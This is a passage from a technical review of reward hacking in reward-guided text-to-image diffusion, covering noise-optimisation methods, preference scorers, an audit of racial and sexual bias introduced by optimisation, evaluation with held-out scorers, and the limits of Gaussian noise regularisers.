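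Surplus detail takes two forms. HPS v2 favours complex compositions with many details, according to *Follow-Your-Preference++*. This is a shortcut, since busy pictures are common. (Shen and colleagues cite earlier findings that scorers prefer smooth images with little detail. The two claims may be about different things, because a crowded scene can still have waxy skin and blank surfaces.)

The other form is texture that doesn't belong to anything in the picture. *Spectral Evolution Search* (2026), which proposes a rival method, tracked DNO as it optimised SDXL images for PickScore over 30 steps. As the score rose, unnatural noise patterns appeared in finely textured areas. The paper classes these patterns as off-distribution and compares them to adversarial examples. DNO may be particularly prone to them because it also adjusts the noise added in the last few sampling steps, when the generator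 has little chance to turn the changes into meaningful content.

Missing prompt content can be an ordinary generator failure or the result of a scorer shortcut. Generators often leave out a requested object even without optimisation, but if a scorer overrates the image because it looks good, optimisation can exploit that error. HPS v2, whose annotators prioritised appearance, and the aesthetic predictor, which ignores the prompt, are obvious candidates for this shortcut. When Hong and colleagues trained on HPS v2, the HPS and aesthetic scores rose while measures of whether the right objects were present clearly fell.

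Stronger pressure can remove the subject altogether. *CoDe* (2025) shows that when universal guidance was used to copy the style of a reference picture, the images matched their prompts poorly at guidance weights of 12 and 24. The paper also tested a method that only selects among candidates at each denoising step, using a score for how well the image file compresses. With 20 to 100 candidates per step, the images matched neither the prompt nor the reference style and no longer looked natural, so this failure does not require gradients. Ordinary best-of-$N$ sampling only chooses among finished images, but a method that selects at every step can build up an image that the generator would almost never make in one run.

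Hong and colleagues found warped objects with every scorer they trained on, including an object detector and a model that measures how well an image matches its prompt. Examples included distorted tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. Generators also make such mistakes without optimisation. If a scorer doesn't penalise them, optimisation won't steer the generator away from them, and the scorer may even rate images with these mistakes higher if they have better colour.

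Drift towards one style is harder to see, because each picture may look fine on its own. Liu and colleagues found that their fine-tuned generator moved towards anime and illustration whenever the prompt did not ask for realism. This is also a shortcut, since those prompts allow illustrations, but it becomes a problem when nearly every image is an illustration. Detecting the drift requires looking at many images, and the most detailed study to do so is about the people in them.

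### An audit of pictures of people

*Bias at the End of the Score*, an audit from April 2026, tested ReNO with one scorer at a time. The scorers were PickScore, ImageReward, HPS v2, the aesthetic predictor and CLIP, and the images came from three one-step generators, SD-Turbo, SDXL-Turbo and PixArt-α DMD. Each run lasted 100 rounds, twice ReNO's usual number, with ReNO's penalty on abnormal noise switched on.

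The control experiment optimised a fixed formula for the amount of fine detail in an image, based on the calculation behind JPEG compression. The formula was not trained on data, so it has no learned preferences about people. The paper's main text describes the control as increasing fine detail, but the appendix describes it as reducing detail. Changes that also occur under the control probably come from the generator or from optimisation in general.

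The first experiment measured sexualised content in images before and after optimisation. Prompts asked for a full-body photo of a male or female person, and most also specified a race and an everyday activity, such as eating a pizza or riding a bike. A classifier sorted the images from before and after optimisation into four levels of sexual or otherwise unsuitable content. Optimising for PickScore raised the share of images above the lowest level by an average of 19% for women and 7% for men. The largest increase, 25%, came from using PickScore with PixArt-α DMD.

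These figures are percentage-point changes in the share from before optimisation to afterwards. For example, if 10% of the pictures of women had been above the lowest level at first, 29% would be above it afterwards. The auditors also measured how much of the visible person was bare skin, excluding the face. Under PickScore, this rose 2.3 times as much for women as for men. Their example images show clothing disappearing and poses becoming sexual during optimisation, although the prompts included no request for either.

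*Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) found that generators fine-tuned on PickScore made more sexual or otherwise unsuitable images than those fine-tuned on HPS v2, even when the prompt was innocent. A likely explanation is PickScore's training data, Pick-a-Pic, which the paper notes contains many sexual or otherwise unsuitable prompts despite moderation. PickScore may have learned some Pick-a-Pic users' preference for such images and applied it to other people's prompts.

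The second experiment was about race and gender. Each prompt named one of 15 occupations, as in "photo of a doctor working in a hospital", but specified neither race nor gender. Generators produce too little variety from such prompts for a useful test, so the auditors searched for initial noise that would give, for example, an Asian female doctor. They then ran ReNO from that noise with the same neutral prompt.

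The classifier assigned each generated image to the group with the closest average CLIP embedding. These averages came from real portraits whose subjects had stated their own race and gender. The search for suitable noise often failed. Of the 1,800 starting images, the classifier labelled 1,114 as White, 461 as Black, 147 as Asian and 78 as Latino.

The first four columns of the table show the percentage of each starting group that the classifier labelled White after optimisation. The last column shows the White share of all 1,800 images, calculated from these rates and the group sizes. This share was 62% before optimisation.

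| Optimised score | Asian | Black | Latino | White | All images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS v2 | 93.2 | 86.1 | 88.5 | 99.1 | 95 |
| ImageReward | 83.7 | 80.5 | 64.1 | 96.7 | 90 |
| CLIP | 40.1 | 32.8 | 35.9 | 86.6 | 67 |
| Control | 15.0 | 10.4 | 33.3 | 90.3 | 61 |
| PickScore | 30.6 | 8.0 | 24.4 | 78.4 | 54 |
| Aesthetic predictor | 15.6 | 5.7 | 38.5 | 63.6 | 44 |

HPS v2 and ImageReward turned most of the non-White people White. The share who changed, averaged equally across the three groups, was 89% for HPS v2 and 76% for ImageReward. It was also about 20% for the control, so some of the change has nothing to do with learned preferences. The auditors had to search hard for noise that gave an unusual result under a neutral prompt, and almost any further change to that noise might let the generator return to its default.

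PickScore and the aesthetic predictor did no worse than the control by this measure. They also changed many White people into members of other groups, so the White share of all images fell. Optimisation against a preference scorer can therefore raise or lower the White share, depending on the scorer.

Gender changed less. Guidance with ImageReward turned 38.6% of the women into men and 9.6% of the men into women. The figures were 25.8% and 13.4% with CLIP, about 11% to 12% in each direction with PickScore, and 8.8% and 3.1% with the control.

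### Bias in the scores themselves

The auditors then scored existing images, without optimising any, from three datasets of matched pictures that differ in the race or gender of the people but are otherwise roughly the same. HPS v2 and ImageReward tended to rank pictures of White people highest and those of Asian people lowest, even for unflattering prompts such as "a photo of a dishonest person".

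Occupations produced the largest gender differences. Scorers tended to give men higher scores for jobs that US labour statistics show are mostly done by men, and women higher scores for jobs mostly done by women. Men also scored higher for many mostly female jobs, but women did not score higher for any mostly male job. The differences were smaller in a dataset whose pictures include uniforms and workplaces, perhaps because scorers rely less on gender when a picture contains better evidence of the job.

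The auditors suggest that the scorers' racial ranking could directly explain why people in optimised images become White. This explanation fits the results for HPS v2 and ImageReward well. It fits PickScore less well, because PickScore also ranked White people somewhat higher, but optimising for it reduced their share. A score difference between two matched photographs does not determine how optimisation changes an image, because the optimiser can also change the lighting, clothing, pose and background.

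When the auditors minimised the HPS v2 score, 16.2% of the White people became Black and 11.7% became Asian, compared with 0.2% and 0.4% when they maximised it. This supports the idea that the scorer drives the change. However, 23.6% of the Black people still became White during minimisation, so the reversal is only partial.

All these figures depend on automatic classifiers. The race classifier uses CLIP features, and HPS v2 is a fine-tuned CLIP, so optimising HPS v2 might change the classifier's output more than the visible person. This can't be the whole explanation, because ImageReward uses BLIP and gave a similar result. Lighting is another possible source of error, since HPS v2 favours bright pictures. The auditors considered classifying skin tone instead but found it too sensitive to lighting. The Latino figures are the least certain, because there were only 78 starting images, and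 a third of those became White even under the control.

The auditors point out that what counts as unsuitable varies between cultures, and that the classifier for sexual content may flag some kinds of bodies more readily than others. If it were more likely to flag women by a constant amount, that bias would largely cancel out in a before-and-after comparison. But the comparison would still be skewed if the classifier reacted more strongly to a change in a woman's clothing than to the same change in a man's. The matched datasets are imperfect too, because the people in them also differ in things like earrings and facial hair.

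Still, the differences between scorers are much larger than these problems would easily explain. Both the sexualised images and the change of race are shortcuts. A White doctor is an ordinary output for the prompt, so someone who saw only that image would see nothing wrong with it.

### More varied pictures, fewer kinds of people

Eyring and colleagues report that ReNO makes images more varied, which seems to contradict the audit. For each of 110 prompts, they generated images from 50 random seeds and measured how similar the images were to one another. They measured similarity using features from DINO, a network trained on unlabeled images, and using LPIPS, which compares images through the features of an image classifier.

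| | DINO similarity | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|
| SD-Turbo | 0.770 | 0.382 |
| SD-Turbo with ReNO | 0.712 | 0.246 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, 50 steps | 0.623 | 0.243 |
| SDXL-Turbo | 0.835 | 0.391 |
| SDXL-Turbo with ReNO | 0.763 | 0.291 |
| SDXL, 50 steps | 0.700 | 0.351 |

LPIPS is normally a distance, so lower numbers should mean less variety. Eyring and colleagues treat it as a similarity, perhaps because they subtracted the distance from one. The DINO result, which does not have this ambiguity, also shows more variety after optimisation. By this measure, ReNO closed between 40% and 53% of the gap in variety between the one-step generators and their slower counterparts.

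*Gradient Preconditioning for Efficient and Reliable Reward-Guided Generation* (2026) found no loss of diversity either, using a different noise-optimisation method with the aesthetic predictor as the target. It measured diversity with the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct images a set effectively contains. The score was 6.97 for 1,125 optimised images and 6.42 for unoptimised images from the same initial noise.

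These results and the audit can both be right, because they measure different things. DINO and LPIPS respond to the whole picture, including its layout, background, colours and camera angle. Fifty pictures of doctors could vary more in all of these after optimisation even if every doctor had become White. The prompts also matter, because Eyring and colleagues used a general collection in which many prompts do not mention people.

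The studies also had different starting points. Eyring and colleagues began with ordinary random noise, from which one-step generators already produce rather similar images, so there may have been little racial variety to lose. The auditors deliberately created that variety first. Measured with the same kind of calculation as the Vendi score, HPS v2 reduced the racial mix in their images from the equivalent of 2.7 equally common groups to 1.3, though a score computed on whole images might not change at all.

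The audit also tested scorers one at a time, rather than in the combination of four that ReNO normally uses. That combination might well make people in the images White too, since ImageReward has the most influence on its total score.

### Checking with another scorer

The target score is a poor measure of how good the resulting images are. Xu and colleagues generated 64 images per prompt with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and used different scorers to select the best. The images selected with ImageReward had an average ImageReward score of 1.34, compared with 0.70 for those selected with PickScore. But people preferred the two sets to the unselected images about equally often, 73.3% and 72.2% of the time. ImageReward's advantage over PickScore was therefore almost entirely in its own score, even though the scorers were used only to select images, without gradients.

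Held-out scorers are the usual alternative. They take little compute and work on single images, and a fall in their scores is a useful warning. When Tang and colleagues optimised against the aesthetic predictor without a regulariser, the HPS v2 and PickScore values fell. When Hong and colleagues trained on HPS v2, PickScore did not rise consistently, even though both scorers are fine-tuned versions of CLIP.

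A rise in the second scorer's score is harder to interpret, because scorers can share more than a network type. ImageReward and HPS v2 use different networks, but both were built with real users' prompts from DiffusionDB. In the audit, optimising for either one also turned most people in the images White. Someone who optimised for HPS v2 and used ImageReward as the check would probably see both scores rise as the people changed race. PickScore would be the better check for this failure, even though it uses the same type of network as HPS v2.

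Several scorers also fail to detect damaged objects. Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images, each pair for the same prompt, with one clean image and one that had visible structural faults. HPS v2 preferred the clean image in 53% of pairs, which is no better than chance for a test of this size. ImageReward preferred it in 68%, counting ties as half, and the aesthetic predictor in 42%. None of the three is reliable enough to show that an optimised image has the right number of limbs.

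Oversaturation causes a similar problem, since the target and held-out scorers may both reward it. *Guidance Matters* proposes estimating how much classifier-free guidance a method effectively adds, then comparing its images with ordinary ones generated at that strength to check whether the method is any better than turning up the guidance.

The clearest example of failure comes from Shen and colleagues, who fine-tuned FLUX.1-dev on HPS v2.1. Ten trained annotators and three experts took part in rating images for 500 prompts. The last column of the table gives the percentage of images rated "excellent" overall. ReFL and DanceGRPO are existing fine-tuning methods, and SRPO is the team's own.

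| | HPS v2.1 (target) | Aesthetic | PickScore | ImageReward | GenEval | Rated excellent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.289 | 5.87 | 22.67 | 1.12 | 0.678 | 5.3% |
| ReFL | 0.298 | 5.90 | 22.98 | 1.20 | 0.656 | 3.1% |
| DanceGRPO | 0.297 | 6.02 | 22.80 | 1.22 | 0.585 | 3.7% |
| SRPO | 0.289 | 6.19 | 23.04 | 1.12 | 0.665 | 29.4% |

With the existing methods, ReFL and DanceGRPO, the target score and all three held-out scores rose, but people rated fewer images excellent. With SRPO, HPS v2.1 and ImageReward hardly changed, while the share of excellent images rose more than fivefold. The scores therefore reflected neither the decline nor the large improvement. The GenEval score fell for both existing methods, but it also fell slightly for SRPO. The share of excellent images doesn't measure changes among those rated good or bad, and the team had an interest in promoting its own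 method, but these results make agreement among held-out scorers seem much less reassuring.

Some researchers also use a held-out scorer to decide when to stop. *Gradient Preconditioning for Efficient and Reliable Reward-Guided Generation* reports an aesthetic score of 8.91 on the condition that PickScore had not fallen. This is a sensible precaution, but PickScore is no longer a fully independent check on a result it was used to choose.

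### Distances, judges and human votes

Distribution distances such as FID and CMMD can detect off-distribution images even if every scorer rates them highly. In *CoDe*'s compression experiment, for example, the distance from the unmodified generator was large and the images looked unnatural.

A distance between image distributions measures change, whether that change is improvement or damage. If half of a generator's portraits have malformed hands, an optimiser that fixes them all must change the distribution. Distances can also miss shortcuts that affect only a small part of the picture, and because they need many images, they can't be used to check whether one particular image has gone wrong. CMMD uses CLIP features, so it is less independent of CLIP-based scorers than it may appear.

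Measures of prompt match are better at catching failures like the white duck. Tang and colleagues used the CLIP score and a second image-text matching score, and both were lower for images that had drifted from the prompt. These measures work only for things the prompt mentions, so with the prompt "photo of a doctor", they don't detect a shift toward White doctors or oversaturated colors.

Vision-language judges can score images by more specific criteria. Hong and colleagues asked a 7-billion-parameter model whether an image contained unrealistic artifacts and used the probability of "no" as the score. They automatically improved the question's wording using about 200 example images. The resulting judge scored the clean image higher in 80% of the test pairs, well above the other scorers.

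A vision-language model used as a judge mainly finds what it is asked about, and it can be biased. In the audit, the question-answering measure VQAScore ranked White people highest for flattering prompts and much lower for unflattering ones. Judges are also becoming less independent of the scorers, because newer scorers such as HPSv3 use vision-language models too, sometimes from the same family as the judge.

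The effect on realism also depends on the starting model. Hong and colleagues trained two sizes of Janus-Pro on HPS v2 and had GPT-4o rate the realism of the images before and after. The 1-billion-parameter version's rating rose from 0.36 to 0.45, although the researchers found its colours unrealistic after training. The 7-billion-parameter version's rating fell from 0.55 to 0.47. The smaller model may have had so many other faults that the training still helped overall.

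Human votes are the most direct test, but they can be noisy. Eyring and colleagues had a single crowd worker judge each comparison, and they advise reading the votes together with the other results. They asked separately about looks, prompt match and personal preference, which helps show whether an image won for its looks or for how well it matched the prompt.

Raters can also share the scorers' biases, as people did when they ranked attractive faces as better images. Guo and colleagues point out that 89% of HPSv3's annotators were between 18 and 40. Raters similar to them would tend to confirm that scorer's taste. Even a perfectly representative panel can't detect every problem by comparing images in pairs. A rater can say which of two pictures of a doctor is better, but can't tell from them that the optimiser has made almost all the doctors White.

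## Does keeping the noise Gaussian prevent reward hacking?

Many noise-optimisation methods come with a noise regulariser, a penalty or constraint that keeps the optimised noise looking like a random Gaussian draw. Eyring and colleagues explain why this should work. If a well-calibrated generator stays frozen and its noise stays close to the usual distribution, they argue, the images should not show reward hacking. The argument rests on three premises:

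1. A frozen generator turns typical noise into images it would normally make.
2. The regulariser keeps the noise typical.
3. Among images the generator would normally make, a higher score means a better image.

Eyring and colleagues illustrate this by optimising the noise for redness or blueness while the one-step generator HyperSDXL generates a car. A uniformly red or blue image would score highest, but the optimisation changed the car's colour first and then began changing the background. They attribute this to the generator's calibration and the regulariser. About ten steps were enough for a satisfactory picture, so the short run may also have helped.

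### The length of the noise

A regulariser has to keep the noise typical, meaning that the noise has the properties practically all random draws share. Favouring the most probable noise doesn't achieve this. The Gaussian density is highest for an array of zeros, but no random draw comes anywhere near that, because the squares of 16,384 random numbers practically always add up to something close to 16,384. When Tang and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion 1.5 an array of zeros, the image had nothing recognisable in it.

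ReNO's regulariser checks one of these properties, the length of the array. In 16,384 dimensions, its term $K(z)$ is largest at a length of $\sqrt{16{,}383}$, or 127.996. The lengths of random draws vary around that value with a standard deviation of about 0.7, so an array of zeros, whose length is 0, fails this check by a wide margin.

An array of 16,384 ones passes a penalty on the noise's length, even though a generator would never receive such an array by chance. Its length is $\sqrt{16{,}384} = 128$. Fewer than one random draw in 200 comes as close to the ideal length, so the penalty is lower for this array than for nearly all genuine noise. But the average of 16,384 independent standard Gaussian numbers has a standard deviation of 1/128, so this array's average of 1 is 128 standard deviations from zero.

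The penalty is also mild. Near its peak, $K$ falls by roughly the square of the error in length, and ReNO multiplies $K$ by 0.01. Stretching the noise from a length of 128 to 138, about 14 standard deviations, adds a penalty of only about one point. ImageReward alone usually ranges over four points, so a large enough gain in score would outweigh the penalty.

### Testing the mean and covariance

DNO's regulariser is stricter. Tang and colleagues cut the array into $m$ short pieces $z_1, \dots, z_m$ of $k$ numbers each, and measure how far the pieces' mean and covariance are from those of a standard Gaussian:

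$$M_1 = \Big\lVert \frac{1}{m}\sum_i z_i \Big\rVert, \qquad M_2 = \Big\lVert \frac{1}{m}\sum_i z_i z_i^{\top} - I \Big\rVert$$

Two standard results limit the probability that a random draw would have errors at least this large:

$$p_1 = \min\Big\{1,\; 2\,e^{-mM_1^2/(2k)}\Big\}$$

$$p_2 = \min\Big\{1,\; 2\,e^{-\frac{m}{2}\max\left(\sqrt{1+M_2}\,-\,1\,-\,\sqrt{k/m},\;0\right)^2}\Big\}$$

(The paper prints "max" at the start of both formulas, which would make every probability at least 1.)

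With $k = 2$, the default, the array of ones becomes 8,192 copies of the pair $(1, 1)$. Their mean is also $(1, 1)$, so $M_1 = \sqrt{2}$ and the first bound is

$$2\,e^{-8192 \times 2/4} = 2\,e^{-4096}$$

This number has about 1,778 zeros after the decimal point. The covariance test also rejects the array, with $M_2 = 1$ and a bound of about $2e^{-651}$.

The order of the numbers in a Gaussian draw carries no information, so DNO shuffles the array at random, typically 100 times per step. It averages $\log p_1 + \log p_2$ over the shuffled copies and adds this average, multiplied by a weight $\gamma$, to the target score. Even at $\gamma = 0.1$, the weight used for preference scorers, this term would lower the total for the array of ones by about 475 points.

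Tang and colleagues tested the regulariser by optimising brightness for prompts such as "black rabbit" and darkness for prompts such as "white chicken", using 1,000 random seeds. With the regulariser, the score rose slightly more slowly, but the images matched their prompts better throughout, as measured by the CLIP score and a second image-text matching score.

They also compared pairs of images that had reached nearly the same brightness or darkness. The animal was more likely to change colour without the regulariser. With it, the method could produce a black animal on a purely bright background or a white one on a purely dark background. This is good evidence that the regulariser does more than slow the optimisation.

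Their probability measure was also useful as a warning. In the black duck experiment, it fell almost to zero after about 20 steps, when the duck looked blue but had not yet turned white.

The regulariser helped less with preference scorers, which disturb the noise less when optimised. When the aesthetic predictor was the target, the regulariser hardly slowed the rise in the aesthetic score, and it stopped the held-out HPS v2 and PickScore values from falling. Tang and colleagues suggest that the aesthetic predictor itself gives low scores to many off-distribution images.

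Keeping the noise Gaussian only partly prevents reward hacking. *MIRA* repeated the darkness experiment with DNO's regulariser switched on and still got almost completely black pictures, including one without the white cat specified in the prompt.

Shuffling may explain part of this weakness. Suppose someone takes a genuine random draw and sorts its numbers, so that they rise smoothly from about −4 to about 4. No generator ever receives noise like this. But a shuffled copy of the sorted array is statistically identical to a shuffled copy of the original draw, so DNO's penalty treats the two arrays alike. It checks which numbers the array contains but not where they are. (Tang and colleagues do report a low probability for an array made by repeating a quarter-length draw four times. Repetition changes which numbers the array contains, while sorting doesn't.)

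### Checking for patterns

*Moment- and Power-Spectrum-Based Gaussianity Regularization for Text-to-Image Models* (Hwang, Kim and Sung, 2025) fits the earlier regularisers into one framework. It compares the moments of the noise array, which are the averages of its numbers raised to successive powers, with those of a standard Gaussian, whose first four are 0, 1, 0 and 3. ReNO's length penalty effectively checks only the second moment.

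A fourth-moment check can catch noise that the earlier tests miss. An array with equal numbers of +1s and −1s in random order has the right norm, mean and covariance, so it passes both ReNO's and DNO's tests. But its fourth moment is 1, while a standard Gaussian's is 3.

Moments don't depend on how the numbers are arranged, so Hwang and colleagues check for patterns with the Fourier transform, which writes the array as a sum of waves of different frequencies. The strength of the wave at each frequency makes up the array's spectrum. A random draw has equal strength at every frequency, apart from chance variation, while a smooth pattern has most of its strength at a few. When they generated images of a car with FLUX, the picture was visibly degraded if either the noise's values or its spectrum was wrong, even when the other was right.

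Hwang and colleagues average the waves' strengths in random groups of 16 and penalise only the difference between each group's average and 0.875. This leaves the individual strengths free to vary, as they do in real noise. A penalty that maximised the likelihood of each wave's strength would fail for much the same reason that maximising density leads to an array of zeros. On a scale where the average strength is 0.886, the most likely single value is 0.707, and the penalty would push every wave towards it.

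They describe the spectral penalty as a faster method with the same goal as a full covariance test. For an array of $D$ numbers, its computation grows with $D \log D$ instead of $D^2$, which matters for FLUX, where $D$ is 65,536.

However, they too shuffle the array before applying the penalties. Shuffling destroys the order that the spectrum would otherwise reveal, so the sorted array should pass this test too.

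### Projecting the gradient

A large enough gain in score can also outweigh a penalty. *Gradient Preconditioning for Efficient and Reliable Reward-Guided Generation*, which two of the same researchers presented at ICML 2026, uses a constraint instead.

At each step, the method computes the gradient of the score with respect to the noise and takes its Fourier transform. It removes the redundant half of the coefficients and divides the rest into blocks of 16. It then changes the coefficients $y_j$ in each block as little as possible, so that they satisfy

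$$\sum_j |y_j| = \frac{\sqrt{\pi}}{2} \times 16, \qquad \sum_j |y_j|^2 = 16$$

These are the average values for Gaussian noise. Transforming back gives a noise-like gradient, which the optimiser uses for its update. In the experiments, the method also applied this correction to the noise itself after each update.

There is no shuffling here, so the constraint can detect patterns. An array of 16,384 ones has all of its strength in one coefficient of about 90, but the constraint allows at most 2.68. The sorted array would also fail because it has far too much strength at low frequencies.

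An array can satisfy even this constraint without resembling typical noise. The constraint fixes the strengths of the waves but not their positions, so all of their peaks could line up at a single point. The array would then contain one number of about 113, whereas the largest in a random draw of this size is about 4. An optimiser that starts from real noise is unlikely to produce such an array, so this example matters less in practice than the array of ones.

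The next table shows the researchers' results from optimising FLUX-schnell's noise over 200 steps to raise the aesthetic predictor's score. PickScore is multiplied by 100 to match the scale used earlier.

| | Aesthetic score (target) | PickScore | HPS v2 | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 5.99 | 21.9 | 0.296 | 0.83 |
| No regulariser | 7.01 | 21.3 | 0.268 | 0.41 |
| DNO's regulariser | 7.02 | 21.8 | 0.286 | 0.70 |
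| Spectral regulariser | 7.13 | 22.0 | 0.292 | 0.75 |
| Gradient correction only | 8.65 | 21.8 | 0.289 | 0.77 |
| Gradient and noise correction | 8.91 | 22.0 | 0.299 | 0.85 |

The second and third rows are some of the best evidence for regularising noise. The target score is practically the same in both, but ImageReward falls by half without a regulariser and by only 16% with DNO's.

Tight constraints also worked better than loose ones. When the researchers applied the two equations once to the whole spectrum instead of to blocks of 16, the aesthetic score reached 7.88, but PickScore fell to 21.1 and HPS v2 to 0.262, both lower than with no regulariser.

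The full method raised the aesthetic score from 5.99 to 8.91 on a ten-point scale without lowering any of the three held-out scores. This is a much better result than the others in the table, although held-out scorers can miss serious damage. Taken at face value, the rise should mean that ordinary pictures had become extraordinarily beautiful, but the held-out scorers detected hardly any improvement. HPS v2's score rose by only 0.003, even though its annotators put looks first.

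Results with other targets and generators are similar. With PickScore as the target and 1,000 prompts, PickScore rose from 22.7 to 26.6 and HPS v2 from 0.286 to 0.315, while the aesthetic score slipped from 5.71 to 5.62. On SANA-Sprint, the aesthetic score rose from 6.79 to 8.16 and the held-out scores barely moved. (The paper also reports gains on SD-Turbo, but its unoptimised images have an average ImageReward of −2.28, compared with 0.55 in Eyring and colleagues' tests. The baseline was probably faulty.)

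### Typical noise and rare images

Even if a regulariser made the optimised noise pass every general test for Gaussian noise, the generator could still turn that noise into an image it would almost never produce from randomly drawn noise.

The earlier one-dimensional example, in which the scorer returned $x$ and the true value was $x - x^2/4$, shows why. Now let $x$ be the component of a 16,384-dimensional noise array along one direction, and suppose the score depends only on $x$. For random noise, $x$ still follows $N(0,1)$. If an optimiser raises $x$ to 6 and leaves the rest of the array unchanged, the length of the array grows from about 128.0 to 128.14, an increase of a fifth of its usual standard deviation. The mean, covariance and spectrum also hardly change, unless the direction is one that the test measures, such as the overall average.

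The noise therefore looks ordinary, even though random sampling would give an $x$ of 6 or more only once in a billion draws. The score is 6 but the true value is −3, so this is still reward hacking.

The first premise holds for noise drawn at random, since that is how a generator normally makes an image. It may not hold for noise that an optimiser has selected, because a test that doesn't involve the generator or the scorer can't identify which direction in noise space raises the score. A test that did check that direction would in effect check whether the score was unusually high, so enforcing it would mean limiting the score.

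The published results fit this account. In the gradient-preconditioning experiments, the best of 60 unoptimised images averaged an aesthetic score of 6.53, and the best of 200 averaged 6.65. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, both figures imply a standard deviation of about 0.24 points. The optimised score of 8.91 is then about 12 standard deviations above the average, so random sampling would practically never reach it. DNO's score of 8.59 on Stable Diffusion 1.5, about eight standard deviations above average, also came from a run with the regulariser switched on.

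The exact rarity is uncertain, but FID also shows that the images changed as a group. The FID between two independent sets of unoptimised FLUX images was 14.5, while the FID between the optimised set and the unoptimised images made from the same starting noise was 26.8. The paper describes this shift as a genuine improvement, though FID alone can't establish that.

A regulariser can keep the noise in a range that the generator handles well, which probably explains why the images remain coherent. However, the images can still differ from what the generator ordinarily produces.

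### Penalising the image instead

*MIRA* (October 2025) also argues that regularising the noise is not enough. Its main example uses the prompt "generate an image of a fly" with the aesthetic predictor as the target. DNO produced a high-scoring picture with no fly in it, even though the experiments used DNO's regulariser by default. The paper's own method, also called MIRA, kept the fly but scored lower.

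The paper supports its argument with a proposition that noise arrays close to each other need not give similar distributions of images. The proof uses a toy sampler, $x_{t-1} = \theta x_t + \epsilon_t$, where $\epsilon_t$ is fresh noise with variance $\sigma^2$ and $|\theta| > 1$. After $T$ steps from two starting values $z_1$ and $z_2$, the outputs have a KL divergence of

$$\frac{\theta^{2T}(\theta^2-1)}{2\sigma^2(\theta^{2T}-1)}\,(z_1-z_2)^2$$

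The factor multiplying the squared distance grows without limit as $\theta$ increases, so no single bound covers every generator. But a frozen generator has a fixed $\theta$, so the divergence is proportional to the squared distance. With $\theta = 1.1$ and $\sigma = 1$, the factor settles at about 0.1 after many steps.

The proposition also concerns the wrong distance, the one between the optimised noise and the starting noise. None of the regularisers above limits it. They check whether the noise is typical. Two independent random draws of 16,384 numbers are about 181 apart, and both are typical. They give different pictures, as they should. A small change in the noise that turns one ordinary picture into another isn't reward hacking either. The argument about a single direction is a better reason to doubt noise regularisers.

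MIRA's intended penalty is the KL divergence between images generated from the optimised noise $z$ and images generated from the starting noise $z_0$. This would keep each image close to its own starting image, which is stricter than keeping it among the generator's ordinary images. But the divergence is meaningful only if some randomness remains once $z$ is fixed. In the main experiments, $z$ includes all the noise the sampler uses, so each $z$ gives exactly one image, and the divergence between two different images is infinite.

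In practice, the method minimises a different quantity:

$$-r(x_0) + \beta\,(S_0 - S), \qquad S = \sum_t \sigma_t^2\,\lVert s(x_t)\rVert^2$$

Here $s(x_t)$ is the generator's estimate of the gradient of the log-density at each step, $\sigma_t^2$ is the sampler's variance at that step, $S_0$ is the same sum for the starting image, and $\beta$ is the penalty's weight. The paper presents $S_0 - S$ as an approximate upper bound on the KL divergence. A KL divergence is never negative, so an upper bound on it can't be either, but $S_0 - S$ is negative whenever $S$ is larger than $S_0$. The paper attributes the small negative values it measured to sampling error, although the formula also allows large ones.

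The algorithm computes $S_0$ once, before the optimisation starts, so $S_0$ is a constant and has no gradient. The algorithm therefore uses each update only to increase $r + \beta S$, without reference to the starting image. The derivation gives no reason why a large $S$ should keep the fly in the picture.

MIRA could still work, and the experiments give some support. On 45 animal prompts, MIRA's images were closer than DNO's to a reference set of 900 unoptimised images, with a CMMD of 0.063 compared with 0.281. In a study with 100 volunteers and 50 images, people preferred MIRA's images to DNO's in 80.3% of comparisons, counting ties as half.

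However, the two methods had not reached similar scores. The table gives the average scores on the animal prompts and the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred MIRA to DNO.

| Target | Unoptimised | MIRA | DNO | MIRA preferred to DNO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic predictor | 5.37 | 5.65 | 9.04 | 80% |
| Brightness | −0.12 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 78% |
| Darkness | 0.09 | 0.89 | 1.04 | 64% |

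With the aesthetic predictor, MIRA achieved only 8% of DNO's gain, and best-of-50 sampling scored higher, at 6.11. Images optimised this little will stay close to the unoptimised ones. The human study used the same predictor as its target, so it mainly shows that people prefer lightly optimised images to heavily optimised ones. It doesn't show that MIRA's penalty works better than optimising less.

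A fairer test would stop DNO when its score matched MIRA's. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, DNO reached a score of 5.75 after one minute, slightly higher than MIRA's score after five minutes. The MIRA paper doesn't compare its images with DNO's at that stage.

The brightness and darkness results are more convincing, because MIRA achieved 87% and 84% of DNO's gain and the judge still preferred its images. The judge was instructed to avoid oversaturated, oversharpened and completely black or white pictures, but those instructions are reasonable.

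With HPS v2 as the target, people preferred MIRA to DNO 55.75% of the time on SDXL, and to ReNO 63.35% of the time on SDXL-Turbo. The paper doesn't report the methods' scores in these comparisons, so it is unclear whether MIRA gave better images for the same gain in score or again made smaller changes.

### Ordinary images with the wrong score

The third premise fails even when the noise and the image are both typical. In the audit of pictures of people, optimising for HPS v2 or ImageReward turned most non-White people White, even though ReNO's penalty on the length of the noise was on throughout.

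Even a perfect regulariser would probably not have prevented this, although the actual penalty is weak enough to allow an array of ones. The generators usually drew White people for these prompts, so many typical noise samples produce a White doctor. Suppose nine in ten of a generator's doctors are White. Keeping only those pictures would add a KL penalty so small that, at $w = 10$, an average score gain of about 0.01 points would offset it.

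The same reasoning applies to other shortcuts, such as vivid colour and busy compositions.

MIRA's intended KL penalty might help more in this case, at least with a sampler that keeps some randomness. It compares the result with images from the same starting noise, so it would discourage turning a Black doctor into a White one even though both are ordinary outputs. The penalty MIRA uses in practice loses this advantage because its updates no longer depend on the starting image.

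### Stopping early and mixing scorers

ReNO combines its regulariser with a limit of 50 steps. In the one-dimensional example, the outputs are best after 20 steps, so stopping there prevents all of the later harm. Stopping early works even though the noise looks typical throughout, because it limits movement in whichever direction the scorer rewards.

It is hard to know when to stop optimising, because the target score does not show when reward hacking begins and a held-out scorer may share the target's errors. A fixed number of steps also affects prompts differently, because some images respond to optimisation much faster than others. ReNO returns the highest-scoring image from the run, so if the score rises steadily, it returns the most heavily optimised image.

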